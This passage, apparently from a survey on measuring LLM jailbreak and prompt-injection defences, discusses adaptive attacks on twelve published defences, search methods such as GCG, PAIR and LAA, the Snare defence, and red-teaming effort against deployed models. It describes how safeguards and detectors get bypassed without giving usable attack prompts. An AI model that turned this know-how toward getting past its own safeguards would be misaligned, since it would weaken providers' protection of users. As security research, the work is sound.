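Another defence trains the model to state the user's intent before it answers. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) report that, of the defences they compared, this one made attacks take the most iterations and succeed least often. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 19%, and the rate for LAA, the random search guided by token probabilities, fell from 90% to 7%. Yeo et al. capped LAA at 200 iterations because its success usually levels off early. That cap may be too low for a defence that slows the search, so LAA might have succeeded more often with more iterations.

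Slowing the attacker's search helps most on a hosted model, where each extra failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. It helps much less when the attacker has the weights, since nobody monitors the attacker's own copy and fine-tuning can remove refusals with little compute.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Many defences have looked strong only until someone designed an attack for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. These included gradient search, a genetic search in which a language model proposes the changes, and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning.

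| Type of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Separate detectors | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

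Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks, and both failed almost completely. The other ten results concern prompt injection, so only two of the twelve are direct evidence about jailbreak defences.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Collectively, the humans broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. A 0% success rate from an automated attack is therefore weak evidence that no attack exists.

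The study set no tight limit on computation because it aimed to find out whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that took. It therefore doesn't refute the claim that a defence makes attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs. That is a sensible standard for a model the attacker can run privately, but a provider that can suspend accounts may still gain a lot from a defence that raises the number of failed attempts before a success from 10 to 100. The attacks on the detectors also used each detector's confidence score as feedback, and a public service can withhold that score.

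### A robust model or a stalled search

Snare was not one of the twelve. Its 0% result after 4,000 iterations could mean that no working suffix exists, or that one exists but GCG can't find it. Running the same algorithm for longer can't fully settle which. The search was still making slow progress, with the average loss falling from 1.19 after 1,000 iterations to 0.95 after 4,000. We would also expect this if Snare had only made the loss harder to search, as it was designed to do.

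A more informative test is to take suffixes that work on the undefended model and try them on the defended one. If the defence has only made these suffixes harder to find, they should still work. Du and colleagues ran this test and the success rate fell to zero, which is good evidence that Snare does more than hinder the optimiser's search. The result doesn't rule out other suffixes that would work on the defended model.

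Searching without gradients can help find working prompts that a gradient-based attack misses. LAA, which the *Snare* paper calls JSAA, succeeded on 5% of behaviours on the defended Qwen model without leaving a fingerprint, while GCG succeeded on none. This shows that there are working prompts GCG didn't find. It doesn't prove that a suffix alone would have worked, because LAA also puts a template around the request.

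Testers should also change what the attack optimises. All of Du and colleagues' adaptive tests used GCG with the token-forcing loss, which Snare's training manipulates. An attacker model trained on scores for complete replies, like the one Nasr and colleagues used, would be a harder test, as would people who know how the defence works. Against MELON, attack success rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker had details of the defence.

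Finally, the tester needs to show that the attack works. It should succeed on the undefended model, and its success rate on the defended model should rise when the tester relaxes the limits, for example by allowing a much longer suffix. If the rate stays at zero even then, the attack may be broken. A defence that survives all these tests deserves more confidence, but Nasr and colleagues point out that experiments can never prove a defence robust.

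### How much effort deployed models take

Official tests of deployed systems usually report effort in hours of expert work or computation, which can't be compared directly with counts of target calls. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. For requests about biological misuse, jailbreaking one system took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

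Those two systems don't establish a general trend, because protection is uneven. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies compares 5 hours for biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

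Expert hours may also become a poor measure of an attack's difficulty, since automated attacks like AISI's can get past even the best-defended systems.

OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, counting only the target model's computation and not the attacker models'. This testing found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so an outsider would probably need more effort to find the same weaknesses.

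Four private companies also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. The criteria required a jailbreak to get forbidden help from the model while leaving it capable enough to do the task. Some attempts may therefore have produced a harmful reply without qualifying.

OpenAI also reports how well Astra resists attackers who adapt over several turns, for different numbers of attempts. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the score is one minus the attack success rate at n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, but this test excludes its production filters.

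*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working on both models. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise their prompts over repeated attempts. These attacks produce more failed attempts that a provider could notice than a template that works on the first call.
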